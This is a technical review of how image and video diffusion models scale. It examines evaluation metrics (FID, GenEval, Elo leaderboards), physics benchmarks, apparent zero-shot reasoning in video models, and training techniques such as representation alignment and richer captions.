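Each doubling of parameters adds about 3 points to the overall score, and the score has a 0.99 correlation with the logarithm of model size, though this is based on only four models. Scores for individual skills rise less regularly with size. Counting hardly improved between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the smallest model had the best colour score of the four. Preference tuning, which adjusts a finished model using people's choices between images, raised the counting score by more than that fourfold increase in size did.

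Esser and colleagues also ran a preliminary video study on clips of 16 frames, starting from their image models. As with images, validation loss fell smoothly as model size and training increased, and it correlated with human preference. They saw no saturation in either study and proposed validation loss as a simple, general measure of model performance.

Using loss to judge quality is reasonable when comparing sizes or checkpoints of one model. Within a family that shares its data and training recipe, most measures improve together, so a high correlation between loss and quality is unsurprising. The correlation doesn't carry over to models with different recipes, and Esser and colleagues themselves warn that the losses of such models need not track sample quality.

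Replacing half the training captions with descriptions from a vision-language model raised their 15-block network's GenEval score from 43 to 50 percent, about as much as increasing depth from 18 to 30 blocks did. They also switched to an autoencoder with 16 numbers per latent cell instead of four. The larger latents are harder to predict, but FID improved faster with model size when the network was trained on them. Choosing the autoencoder with the lowest velocity loss could therefore have ruled out the one that led to better images.

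### The best model depends on the score

The ABRA study tested whether image scores follow scaling laws of their own. Chickering and colleagues tried a range of guidance strengths for each model and kept the best result for each score. They generated 50,000 images for FID and 25,000 for the other scores. These best results all improved with training compute $C$ along a power law, in most cases with a constant added. For KID, a relative of FID, the data did not determine the constant, and the score fell roughly as $C^{-0.11}$. At that rate, a hundred times the compute lowers KID by about 40 percent.

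The best guidance strength fell as models grew and trained for longer, so comparing all the models at one strength would have put some in the wrong order. But the scaling exponents changed little when the researchers refitted the laws at each fixed strength, so tuning the guidance did not create the trend.

All the scores improved with compute, but the best training plan depended on which score was used. The table gives the best number of tokens per parameter for each score, and how that number would change if compute grew a hundredfold along the fitted trend.

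| Score | Network that processes the images | Best tokens per parameter | Change with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | −24% |
| DMMD | DINOv2 | 133 | −45% |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | −21% |
| FID | Inception | 182 | +74% |
| Loss | None | About 200 | About 0 |
| KID | Inception | 257 | +74% |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | −48% |

CLIPScore compares each image with its prompt. The other image scores compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the internal features of an existing network: CLIP, Inception (trained to classify ImageNet photographs), or DINOv2 (trained on images without labels).

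As the compute budget grows, data should grow faster than model size if quality is measured by FID or KID, and more slowly if it is measured by CLIPScore or CMMD. The best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore falls with budget under CMMD, although it starts as the highest in the table. The best ratios under FID and CMMD would both be about 230 tokens per parameter at roughly six times the typical budget in the fit. At larger budgets, the ratio under FID would be higher.

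The choice of feature network seems to matter more than the distance formula. KID and KDD both use a kernel distance, but the best ratio is 257 for KID, which uses Inception features, and 121 for KDD, which uses DINOv2 features. The best ratios for CMMD and DMMD differ by a similar factor. Smaller gaps in the table may be noise, because the fits use only five models and evaluation noise alone made even the loss-based ratio quite uncertain.

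Chickering and colleagues conclude that no single score can define the compute-optimal model. They did not collect human preferences, so their results can't show which ratio produces the images people like best.

They also measured how useful each model's internal features were for recognising objects. They froze the diffusion model and trained a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, on its activations to name the object in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was highest with activations from the middle layers and inputs that were about 70 percent noise. Accuracy rose predictably with compute, but at a given compute budget the best model for recognition was larger and trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the best model for generation.

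The best ratio for recognition increased with compute, whereas the best ratio for loss stayed near 200. Chickering and colleagues estimate that the two would meet at about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, with a model of 6 billion parameters. The estimate is rough because that much compute is about five times their largest budget. Within the range they tested, a laboratory that wants one network for both understanding and generating images has to compromise between the two ratios.

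### FID and GenEval near their limits

FID summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its Inception features, then measures the distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

These averages can be nearly right even when a few images contain obvious mistakes. Inception's features also come from training to sort photographs into a thousand categories, a task that involves neither spelling nor matching images to captions.

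At low FID values, other sources of error become as large as the differences between generators. Two finite samples of real photographs have an FID above zero, and the autoencoder adds its own error. When Esser and colleagues compressed and restored real images, the FID was 2.41 with four numbers per latent cell and 1.06 with 16. The best ImageNet generators now score about 1.3. The test images differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a better transformer may improve FID only slightly at that level.

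GenEval has a clearer ceiling. It has only 553 short prompts, and its object detector was trained on ordinary photographs. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models to check whether the automatic scores were still accurate. The last column gives the human score after a language model added detail to each prompt.

| Model | Automatic score | Human score | Human score, expanded prompts |
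|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | Not tested |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

The automatic score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Newer models produce pictures unlike the photographs the detector was trained on, and it can mislabel them. In one example, it labelled Bagel's dining table a bench. Gemini has a lower automatic score than Bagel and Qwen-Image but a higher human score than either. Papers often present gains of 2 or 3 points on this test as progress, though the error for Gemini is much larger than that.

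With expanded prompts, the four newest models score between 94.8 and 96.7 percent on GenEval. At that level, two equally good models could differ by about 2.6 points by chance over 553 images, so the test can no longer reliably distinguish the four. Kamath and colleagues conclude that GenEval had been saturated for more than a year.

*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving how images follow complex prompts, reports that GPT-5.5 rated 190 of 227 images that failed GenEval's automatic test as correct. This suggests that most of the remaining failures on GenEval are scoring errors, though the audit covered only failed images and relied on another model's judgement.

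### Harder tests for image models

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement with 800 prompts, such as a request for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Each prompt has 3 to 10 elements, and an image passes only if every element is right. Of the best model's images, 35.8 percent passed.

This score is well below the model's accuracy on single elements. If every element had the same independent chance of being right, a model with 84 percent accuracy per element would get about 36 percent of whole prompts right. Raising that accuracy to 95 percent would double the score to 72 percent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look slow at first and then sudden, depending on how the test combines its parts.

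*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts designed to be very hard, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The grading program has a vision-language model draw boxes or lines around the relevant objects in each image, then checks the marked evidence with ordinary code. On questions that needed such markings, drawing them raised agreement with human graders from 68 to 92 percent.

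Google's Nano Banana Pro met every hard requirement on 23.9 percent of the prompts that the program could grade, the best result for an image generator. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 percent, or 33.0 percent when a language model rewrote the prompts first, with no change to the image generator. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 percent by writing code that draws the picture, although its images rated lower for appearance. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in working out what the image should contain, and a larger denoising network may not help much with that.

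The test also can't measure the effect of size among low-scoring models, because their scores are all close to zero. Versions of SANA with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters scored 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0 percent. FLUX.2's 32-billion-parameter version scored 3.5 percent, while related models with 4 and 9 billion parameters both scored 2.9 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark provides little information about weaker models. The program also leaves out images it can't mark up, which are more common for low-scoring models, so those models' scores cover fewer tasks.

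Open models have published sizes, but they score near zero on GenOlympiad. Commercial models' scores vary more, but their makers disclose neither size nor training compute, and some may not be diffusion transformers. The test therefore doesn't provide a usable scaling curve for either group.

### What MAGI-2's Elo gain means

Comparisons between pairs of outputs avoid a fixed maximum score. People see two videos made from the same prompt, without knowing which model produced which, and choose one. The Elo system turns many such choices into ratings, so that a model rated $\Delta$ points above another should win with probability

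$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean an even chance, a lead of 100 points means 64 percent, and a lead of 200 points means 76 percent.

*MAGI-2* reports that its model averages 1150.3 across four leaderboards run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 998.5 for the smaller Preview. The leaderboards cover video generated from text and from an image, each with and without sound. The 151.8-point difference corresponds to a win rate of about 71 percent against Preview. This rate is approximate because the gap may differ between leaderboards.

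MAGI-2 has nearly five times as many active parameters as the Preview and trained on roughly three times as much data. By the $6ND$ rule, its training took about 14 times as much compute, not counting attention over its longer clips. If compute explained the whole gain, each doubling would add about 40 points, enough for a model to win 56 percent of comparisons against one trained with half the compute.

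That figure is probably too high. Besides the changed post-training, MAGI-2 also upscales to 1080p, and voters could prefer a sharper picture regardless of the base model's size. To isolate the effect of scale, Sand.ai would have to give both base models the same post-training and upscaling and then repeat the vote.

A single vote also combines several qualities. Esser and colleagues asked separate questions about appearance, prompt-following and lettering. Without the largest of its three text encoders, their model still won 50 percent of comparisons with the full model on appearance, but only 46 percent on prompt-following and 38 percent on lettering. An overall preference could hide the loss in lettering if few prompts asked for text.

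### Seven video models within 19 points

Artificial Analysis rates models separately for each task. On 26 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models that animate an image and add sound, had these ratings:

| Model | Released | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 (768p) | July 2026 | 1140 | 1124–1156 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | October 2026 | 1138 | 1123–1153 |
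| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | 1138 | 1121–1155 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | August 2026 | 1132 | 1115–1149 |
| Wan 3.0 | August 2026 | 1127 | 1111–1143 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | August 2026 | 1125 | 1108–1142 |
| Seedance 2.0 | March 2026 | 1121 | 1103–1139 |
| FLUX 3 | July 2026 | 1086 | 1070–1102 |
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 1028 | 1011–1045 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | February 2026 | 1000 | Fixed |

The top seven models are within 19 points of each other, so the highest-rated would beat the seventh only about 53 percent of the time. Seedance 2.0 came out in March and is still statistically tied with models from the summer and autumn, including its successor.

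Either slower progress at the top during 2026 or easy prompts could explain this. When both models do well on a prompt, viewers choose almost at random, which pulls the ratings together and limits how far ahead a better model can get, even though Elo has no maximum. Artificial Analysis was already preparing a new version of the leaderboard with different prompts. The leaderboard also lists no model sizes or training budgets, so even a real slowdown would not show that extra compute had stopped helping.

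The latest available text-to-video ratings are older, from 16 June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied at 1211, ahead of Kling 3.0 Omni at 1099. Without sound, HappyHorse led Seedance by 1357 to 1273, which implies that it would win 62 percent of silent comparisons between the two. Sound apparently erased that lead, so the ratings with audio are a poor guide to picture quality alone.

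Another website, arena.ai, had the same two models in the opposite order on a text-to-video leaderboard that combines silent video and video with sound. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports preliminary ratings there of 1460 for Seedance 2.0 and 1444 for HappyHorse. Predicted win rates depend only on the differences between ratings within one leaderboard, so adding 250 points to every model's rating wouldn't change them. The higher ratings on arena.ai therefore don't mean that its voters liked the videos more than voters on the other website did.

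Artificial Analysis sets its rating scale by giving a reference model 1000 points, and it has changed that model. In August, the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* used Seedance 1.5 Pro as the reference, and Kling 3.0 Pro had 1072 points. In October, Kling became the reference, so its rating dropped to 1000. The gaps between models also changed, by about 30 points in some cases, after the company began counting only its own evaluators' votes in the with-audio ratings. MAGI-2 Preview likewise had 1100 points on the August leaderboard and averaged 998.5 on the newer set that Sand.ai cites. MAGI-2's 1150.3 therefore can't be compared with the October figures in the table.

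Developers may also tune their models to what voters on a particular site like. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that leaderboard rankings partly reflect this tuning, though the finding is not specific to video.

Elo can track progress over time if the prompts, the voters and an old reference model all stay the same. Even then, it measures how often people prefer the new video, and a video can win 71 percent of its comparisons without matching its prompt.

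## Physical realism and reasoning as models grow

A video can match its prompt and please viewers while showing something physically impossible. Two blocks released together on identical ramps might reach the bottom at different times, or a rolling ball might suddenly reverse. If scaling leads to simulators of the physical world, as OpenAI hopes, such errors should become less common as video models grow.

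Researchers disagree about whether a network learns general rules of motion as its predictions improve, or only gets better at matching a new scene to similar training clips and continuing it in the same way. Saman Motamed and colleagues posed this question in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) and called networks that only match patterns "sophisticated pixel predictors". The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities such as how objects fall and liquids flow, but do not enforce physical laws.

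A low loss doesn't show whether a network has learned physical rules or is copying training clips, because it could predict familiar scenes well either way. Unfamiliar scenes are a better test because a copying network has no suitable clip to draw on, whereas a network that has learned that a freely moving ball keeps its speed can apply that rule at any speed.

### A controlled test with simulated balls

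Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion transformers on simulated videos, for which the correct outcome is known exactly. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling while moving sideways. The network received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. A program located the balls by their colour and compared their velocities with the true ones.

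For each kind of motion, the researchers trained networks of 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Every run processed about 26 million videos, counting repeats, so it went through the smallest set about 850 times and the largest about nine times. Tripling the training length made little difference.

When the test balls had sizes and speeds within the training range, larger models and more data both reduced the error. For constant-speed motion, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest network and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on the true videos, so almost no further improvement was possible.

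Outside the training range, the largest network's error was 0.427, about 36 times higher than inside it. More data did not reliably help. As its dataset grew, the 89.5-million-parameter network's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A network with 456 million parameters did no better on constant-speed motion, so the researchers did not train that size on the other two kinds of motion.

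### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which fell and collided. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations out of training. People judged whether the generated videos broke physical laws.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
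|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. Variety is the more likely cause, because the network trained on six combinations handled those six well. Those six included every possible pair of object types, yet the network failed on most new groups of four. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data.

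The larger network also did better. Trained on the same videos for the same number of steps, it produced less than half as many implausible videos from new combinations. Few other studies of physical plausibility vary only model size.

### Signs of copying

Further experiments suggest how the networks handled unfamiliar inputs. In one, the training balls moved either slowly (1.0 to 1.25 units) or quickly (3.75 to 4.0). Given a ball at a speed in between, the network sped it up or slowed it down towards the training speeds. In another, the network trained on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it turned a blue ball in the opening frames into a blue square, or a red square into a red ball.

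These results fit the idea that the networks continue the most similar training example. But the networks could also fill in gaps. When the researchers narrowed the range of missing speeds, the network got most of those speeds right. It also predicted collisions well at untrained pairs of speeds if trained pairs surrounded them, but badly if they lay beyond the edge of the training data.

The study therefore supports saturation only for extrapolation beyond the range of the training data. Performance on familiar motion and new combinations kept improving with scale. How much the failure matters in practice depends on how often users ask for something outside that range. A large collection of real footage includes balls at most everyday speeds, so adding footage can turn extrapolation into interpolation even if the network never learns the physical law. Kang and colleagues caution that covering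 all real scenes is difficult because they vary in so many ways at once.

The study's biggest network has less than half a billion parameters, and each constant-speed network saw only that one kind of motion. Such data doesn't favour a rule that holds at all speeds over one that holds only in the training range. A network trained on many kinds of motion might learn the general rule, but these experiments are too small and narrow to show whether it would, or how large it would have to be.

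### Comparing generated videos with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, contains 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the start of an experiment, as a single frame or a three-second clip, and generates the next five seconds. In the original tests, physical accuracy was poor in every model and largely unrelated to how realistic the videos looked.

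Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found that many errors came from the test itself. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating its speed, so a video in which the ball stopped early was a reasonable answer. After correcting these problems, they scored each video as

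$$s=\frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_{\text{err}}}{v_{\text{err}}}\right)+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right]$$

The three values $v_k$ measure how well the generated movement overlaps with the filmed movement: where it happens, where and when, and where and how strongly. The remaining term uses the pixel error $v_{\text{err}}$. Each $r$ is the same measurement between the two takes of the real experiment. A score of 1, usually reported as 100, therefore means the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

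Of six models that animate a still image, Grok Imagine Video scored highest, at 34.8, and P-Video lowest, at 25.3. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but the scoring method can penalise a plausible video for differing from the filmed outcome.

A commercial model's score can also change while its name stays the same. With the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Prompts written to suit the model raised the April score to 25.3, partly by reducing unwanted camera movement. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the decline with repeated runs but did not explain it.

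Newer scores are higher, but different groups' results don't agree. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Physis-Lang* that Google's Veo 3.1 scores 35.0 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano scores 40.2. Rädsch and colleagues had measured 29.1 for the same Nvidia model, and that 11-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of their six models. Differences in prompts and sampling settings are the most likely causes, and a similar gap between two different models could easily be mistaken for progress.

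The input affects scores even more. According to *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), MAGI-1, an earlier Sand.ai model, scores 30.2 when it starts from one image and 48.4 when it starts from a video clip. A still frame doesn't show how fast things are already moving, so a low score partly reflects missing information rather than poor physics.

### Two objects that must obey the same law

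*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) uses 529 scenes, each with two objects whose movements must be related in a known way, so a generated video can be judged without comparing it to a particular recording. For example, two blocks of different mass sliding down matching ramps should arrive together, because friction and gravity both grow in proportion to mass. The test doesn't require knowing the frame rate or the real size of the scene.

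For a pair of quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ that should be equal, the score is

$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

None of the six video generators scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored around 0.8 for visual quality on VBench. For a single pair, a score of 0.42 means that one quantity is nearly four times the other, such as one block taking almost four times as long as another to slide down. The overall score is harder to interpret because some tests check only which object travels farther. It also excludes the worst failures, because Thozhiyoor and colleagues first discarded videos in which the basic motion was wrong.

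Viewers can miss such errors when a video shows only one moving object. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) describes Veo 3 as able to show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity and conserves momentum. The clip may well look right, but viewers have no second ball to compare it with. Veo 3's successor, Veo 3.1, was among the six models that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested.

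Automatic judges may miss these errors too. The best vision-language model in the study detected violations with 67 percent accuracy, and most models were near chance. Many other physics benchmarks rely on such models to decide whether a video looks plausible.

### Small and large versions of released models

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 with 5 and 14 billion parameters and Cosmos 2.5 with 2 and 14 billion. They conclude that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency. Meng et al. (2025) had similarly found in *Towards World Simulator* that larger models and better prompts were not enough to solve their benchmark, particularly for scenes with motion.

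The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *PhysVid* (2026), which receives extra descriptions of the physics in each part of a clip, scored about a third higher on the VideoPhy benchmark than Wan 2.1 did with either 1.3 or 14 billion parameters. The two Wan models must therefore have scored similarly, although one is more than ten times larger. *PhysVid* also notes that a model's score can vary considerably between evaluations.

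These comparisons are evidence that choosing a larger released model is not enough to fix physical errors. They are weaker evidence about scaling itself, because the researchers tested released models and could not hold data and training equal. Averaging over many kinds of events could also hide improvement on some of them.

A network that produces physically implausible videos may still have learned something about physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on networks' internal activations to tell plausible videos from implausible ones. Probes on three video generators of 1.3 to 2 billion parameters matched and often beat probes on networks designed to represent video. The generators evidently hold information about plausibility that they don't always use when making a video. However, recognising a plausible video is easier than producing one and doesn't require a general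 law of motion.

### Veo 3 on tasks it was not trained for

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, by Google DeepMind researchers Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), makes the strongest published case for new abilities. "Zero-shot" means the model receives only an instruction and an image, with no training for the task. The researchers analysed 18,384 videos, most from seven tasks that they measured systematically.

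In one task, the model had to generate a video of a red circle sliding through a maze to a green circle. A program checked every frame and failed any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal changed. Veo 3 solved 78 percent of five-by-five mazes within ten tries, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2. Veo 3's success rate on a single try could be from 14 to 78 percent, depending on how much the mazes vary in difficulty.

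In another task, the model had to line up all the animals in a picture, and a program counted them. Veo 3 got up to 93 percent right within ten tries. The pictures contained one to nine animals, so random guessing would succeed about 69 percent of the time with ten tries. Veo 2 performed at about that level. Veo 3's result is clearly better than chance, but less impressive than 93 percent sounds.

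The researchers also tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results themselves. The table gives some of Veo 3's success rates.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Retrieve a walnut from an aquarium with a tool | 92% |
| Solve a four-by-four sudoku | 67% |
| Drive a robot to a blue area | 58% |
| Show objects falling on Earth | 50% |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 50% |
| Guide a mouse through a maze to cheese | 17% |
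| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |

With only twelve attempts, these rates are imprecise. The eight successes in the sudoku task are compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 90 percent. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100 percent as a sign that the ability is reliable. By that standard, Veo 3 has many new abilities, but few of them are reliable.

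Prompt wording also had a large effect. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 points for random patterns. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The improvement over Veo 2 was rapid, as the two models were released a few months apart. It is unclear how much of it came from scale, because Google has not disclosed the size, data or training compute of either model.

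### A nine-by-nine sudoku

Sand.ai connects new abilities to scale more directly, saying in *MAGI-2* that enlarging the model and its training data produced "early emergent behaviors we did not train for explicitly". The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) gives an example in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). In a demonstration, the model generated a video of a nine-by-nine sudoku being filled in, given only an instruction and a picture of the puzzle. Sand.ai says it had turned off prompt enhancement and that no language model supplied the answer or the steps.

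A correct nine-by-nine solution can't be a lucky guess. But the report gives no success rate or number of attempts, so a selected video could come from a model that rarely solves such puzzles or from one that often does. If a puzzle has 50 empty squares and the model fills each one correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about one puzzle in 200. At 99 percent per square, it would complete about three in five.

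The cause is also uncertain. Sand.ai deliberately kept complicated footage that developers often filter out to improve how videos look, including clips with on-screen text. This may have helped the model with sudoku, which uses printed digits. The report gives no sudoku result for the smaller Preview model, so readers can't tell whether the ability appeared only at the larger size.

Sand.ai found that such reasoning became harder to trigger after it tuned the model to match people's visual preferences. The same tuning could therefore raise a model's Elo rating while hiding reasoning abilities it acquired earlier.

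### When a language model solves the problem first

Many video services use a language model to expand the user's request into a detailed prompt. If the language model solves a reasoning problem in the request, the video generator only has to draw the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for physics, since an apple in a generated video may fall either because the generator predicted the fall or because the prompt described it.

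*Thinking with Video* (2025) tested the effect directly with Wan 2.5, whose rewriter can be switched off. The model's accuracy on text-based reasoning problems was almost zero with the rewriter off and much higher with it on. The paper suggests that Sora 2's answers to such problems also come from a rewriter, but this could not be tested by switching that rewriter off. Even when Sora 2's answer was right, its video often failed to show a clear and correct line of reasoning.

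Veo 3's service also uses a rewriter, which Wiedemer and colleagues say probably solved the four-by-four sudoku. To check whether the rewriter could also have solved the mazes, the robot task and the symmetry task, they gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts pictures. Gemini could not reliably solve these tasks. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to explain most of Veo 3's success on mazes, although a direct test would switch it off. Gemini beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text, so its difficulty was partly in reading the picture.

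Benchmarks differ in how much the prompt reveals about what happens. *PhyGround* (2026) uses a language model to spell out the physical events and gives the same expanded prompt to all eight generators. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how well a generator follows a description of the physics more than how well it predicts what will happen. Rädsch and colleagues require a prompt to specify the set-up and what starts the event without revealing how it unfolds.

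Rewriting therefore seems to explain nearly all of the success on text problems, and probably on the small sudoku, but much less of the success on mazes. If Sand.ai's account is complete, rewriting can't explain any of MAGI-2's success on the larger sudoku.

### Which failures shrink with scale

The controlled experiments show that scale reduces errors in familiar kinds of motion and in new combinations of familiar objects. Sand.ai saw a similar improvement in generated bodies. 量子位 reports that extra fingers and collapsing movements, which developers used to repair after pretraining, were already much rarer by the end of MAGI-2's pretraining. Ordinary footage contains countless correct hands and movements, so better prediction should remove these errors.

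Scaling networks up to 456 million parameters did not improve their extrapolation to speeds outside the training data, and released models of up to 14 billion parameters still reproduce the exact relations between two moving objects poorly. MAGI-2 still sometimes gets very fast motion wrong. Some reasoning failures also persisted in a newer generation of models. In visual analogies, where the model has to apply one object's change to another, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size that Veo 2 could not, but both scored below chance on reflections and rotations.

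None of these studies measures physical errors or puzzle-solving in large general-purpose models at several sizes with equal data and training. Cosmos 3, which comes in versions of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, could support part of such a test. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned all three versions on the same 183,000 videos, but that equalises only the last stage of training. For mazes and sudoku, even comparing MAGI-2 with its Preview would help if Sand.ai switched off prompt rewriting, tested both models before preference tuning and counted every attempt.

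## Improvements that do not come from a larger training run

A new image or video generator usually differs from its predecessor in more than size. Its developers have often also changed the training images, captions, autoencoder, post-training and sampler, so the improvement isn't evidence about scaling until someone separates the effects of these changes. Benchmark tables can also compare models tested under different settings. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026), a study of video generators, warns that prompt rewriting, resolution and sampling vary between the rows of its VBench comparison.

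The choice of training images alone can greatly affect a model's performance. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same 2.4-billion-parameter diffusion transformer on different image collections. Its GenEval score was 25.9 percent with 39 million web images and 26.3 percent with twice as many. Adding 25 million images made by another generator, FLUX.1 schnell, raised the score to 49.5 percent.

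### Features borrowed from a vision model

A diffusion transformer has to learn what is in a picture as well as how to draw it. Vision encoders such as DINOv2 have already learned much of the first part. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, used one as an extra source of training signal, a method they call REPA. The encoder processes the clean image and gives a vector for each patch. The diffusion transformer processes the noisy version, and a small added network tries to predict those vectors from its activations, usually in the eighth block. The loss becomes

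$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{velocity}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathrm{sim}\big(y_p,\,g(h_p)\big)$$

where $y_p$ is the encoder's vector for patch $p$, $h_p$ is the transformer's activation for that patch, $g$ is the small network, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The encoder stays frozen, and the finished generator doesn't need it.

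Without this help, a diffusion transformer's features were still far less useful for recognising objects than DINOv2's after 7 million steps. The table shows FID on ImageNet after 400,000 steps, without guidance.

| Parameters | FID without alignment | FID with alignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 33.0 | 24.4 | 26% |
| 458 million | 18.8 | 9.7 | 48% |
| 675 million | 17.2 | 7.9 | 54% |

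Without alignment, the largest model needed 7 million steps to reach an FID of 8.3, so by this measure alignment made training more than 17 times faster. That figure excludes the compute used to train DINOv2. The advantage is also smaller in fully trained models, where alignment lowered the best FID with guidance only from 2.06 to 1.80.

Alignment may hinder training in its later stages. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) found that the diffusion and alignment losses at first push the weights in similar directions but eventually in conflicting ones. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a model that works directly on pixels and whose FID got worse late in training. Developers can avoid this by switching alignment off partway through.

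Newer versions learn faster still. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) reports matching the published FID of Yu and colleagues in a twentieth of the steps. That study and *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) both trace most of the benefit to information about how an image's patches relate to each other, not to the encoder's summary of the whole image. The choice of encoder matters too. In *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (2026), aligning with V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, gave worse results than plain flow matching.

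Tong and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer to generate an encoder's features directly. Their representation autoencoder combines a frozen vision encoder, SigLIP 2, with a trained decoder that turns its features back into pixels. Each token holds 1,152 numbers, compared with fewer than 100 in a typical autoencoder. In a matched comparison on GenEval, the 2.4-billion-parameter transformer learned four times faster than with FLUX's autoencoder and scored 49.5 percent against 39.6. But the new autoencoder is worse than FLUX's at reconstructing lettering, with a reconstruction FID of 1.62 against 0.64, and a larger transformer can't fix that.

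### Captions that carry more information

Richer captions had already improved Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 without any change to the network. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured what makes a caption useful. At ByteDance, they continued training one model, BAGEL, in 15 separate runs of 28 billion image tokens each, changing only the captions. Some captions were prose of various lengths, and others were structured lists that named each object and gave its attributes, position and relations to other objects.

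Longer prose hardly changed the loss, while more fields in the structured captions steadily lowered it. To measure a caption's information, the researchers used a vision-language model to calculate how much more probable the caption becomes once the model has the image:

$$G=\sum_t\big[\log p(y_t\mid I,\,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $y_t$ is a token of the caption, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and the sum covers only tokens with real content. A vague compliment is about equally probable with or without the picture, so it adds little. The final losses closely followed a straight line:

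$$L=0.4549-0.0000845\,G$$

A version fitted to nine of the captions predicted the losses for the other six with an average error of 0.0005.

A more informative caption probably lowers the irreducible loss in a scaling law. Its added details rule out some of the clean images that could underlie a noisy one, and a larger network can't rule those images out without the details.

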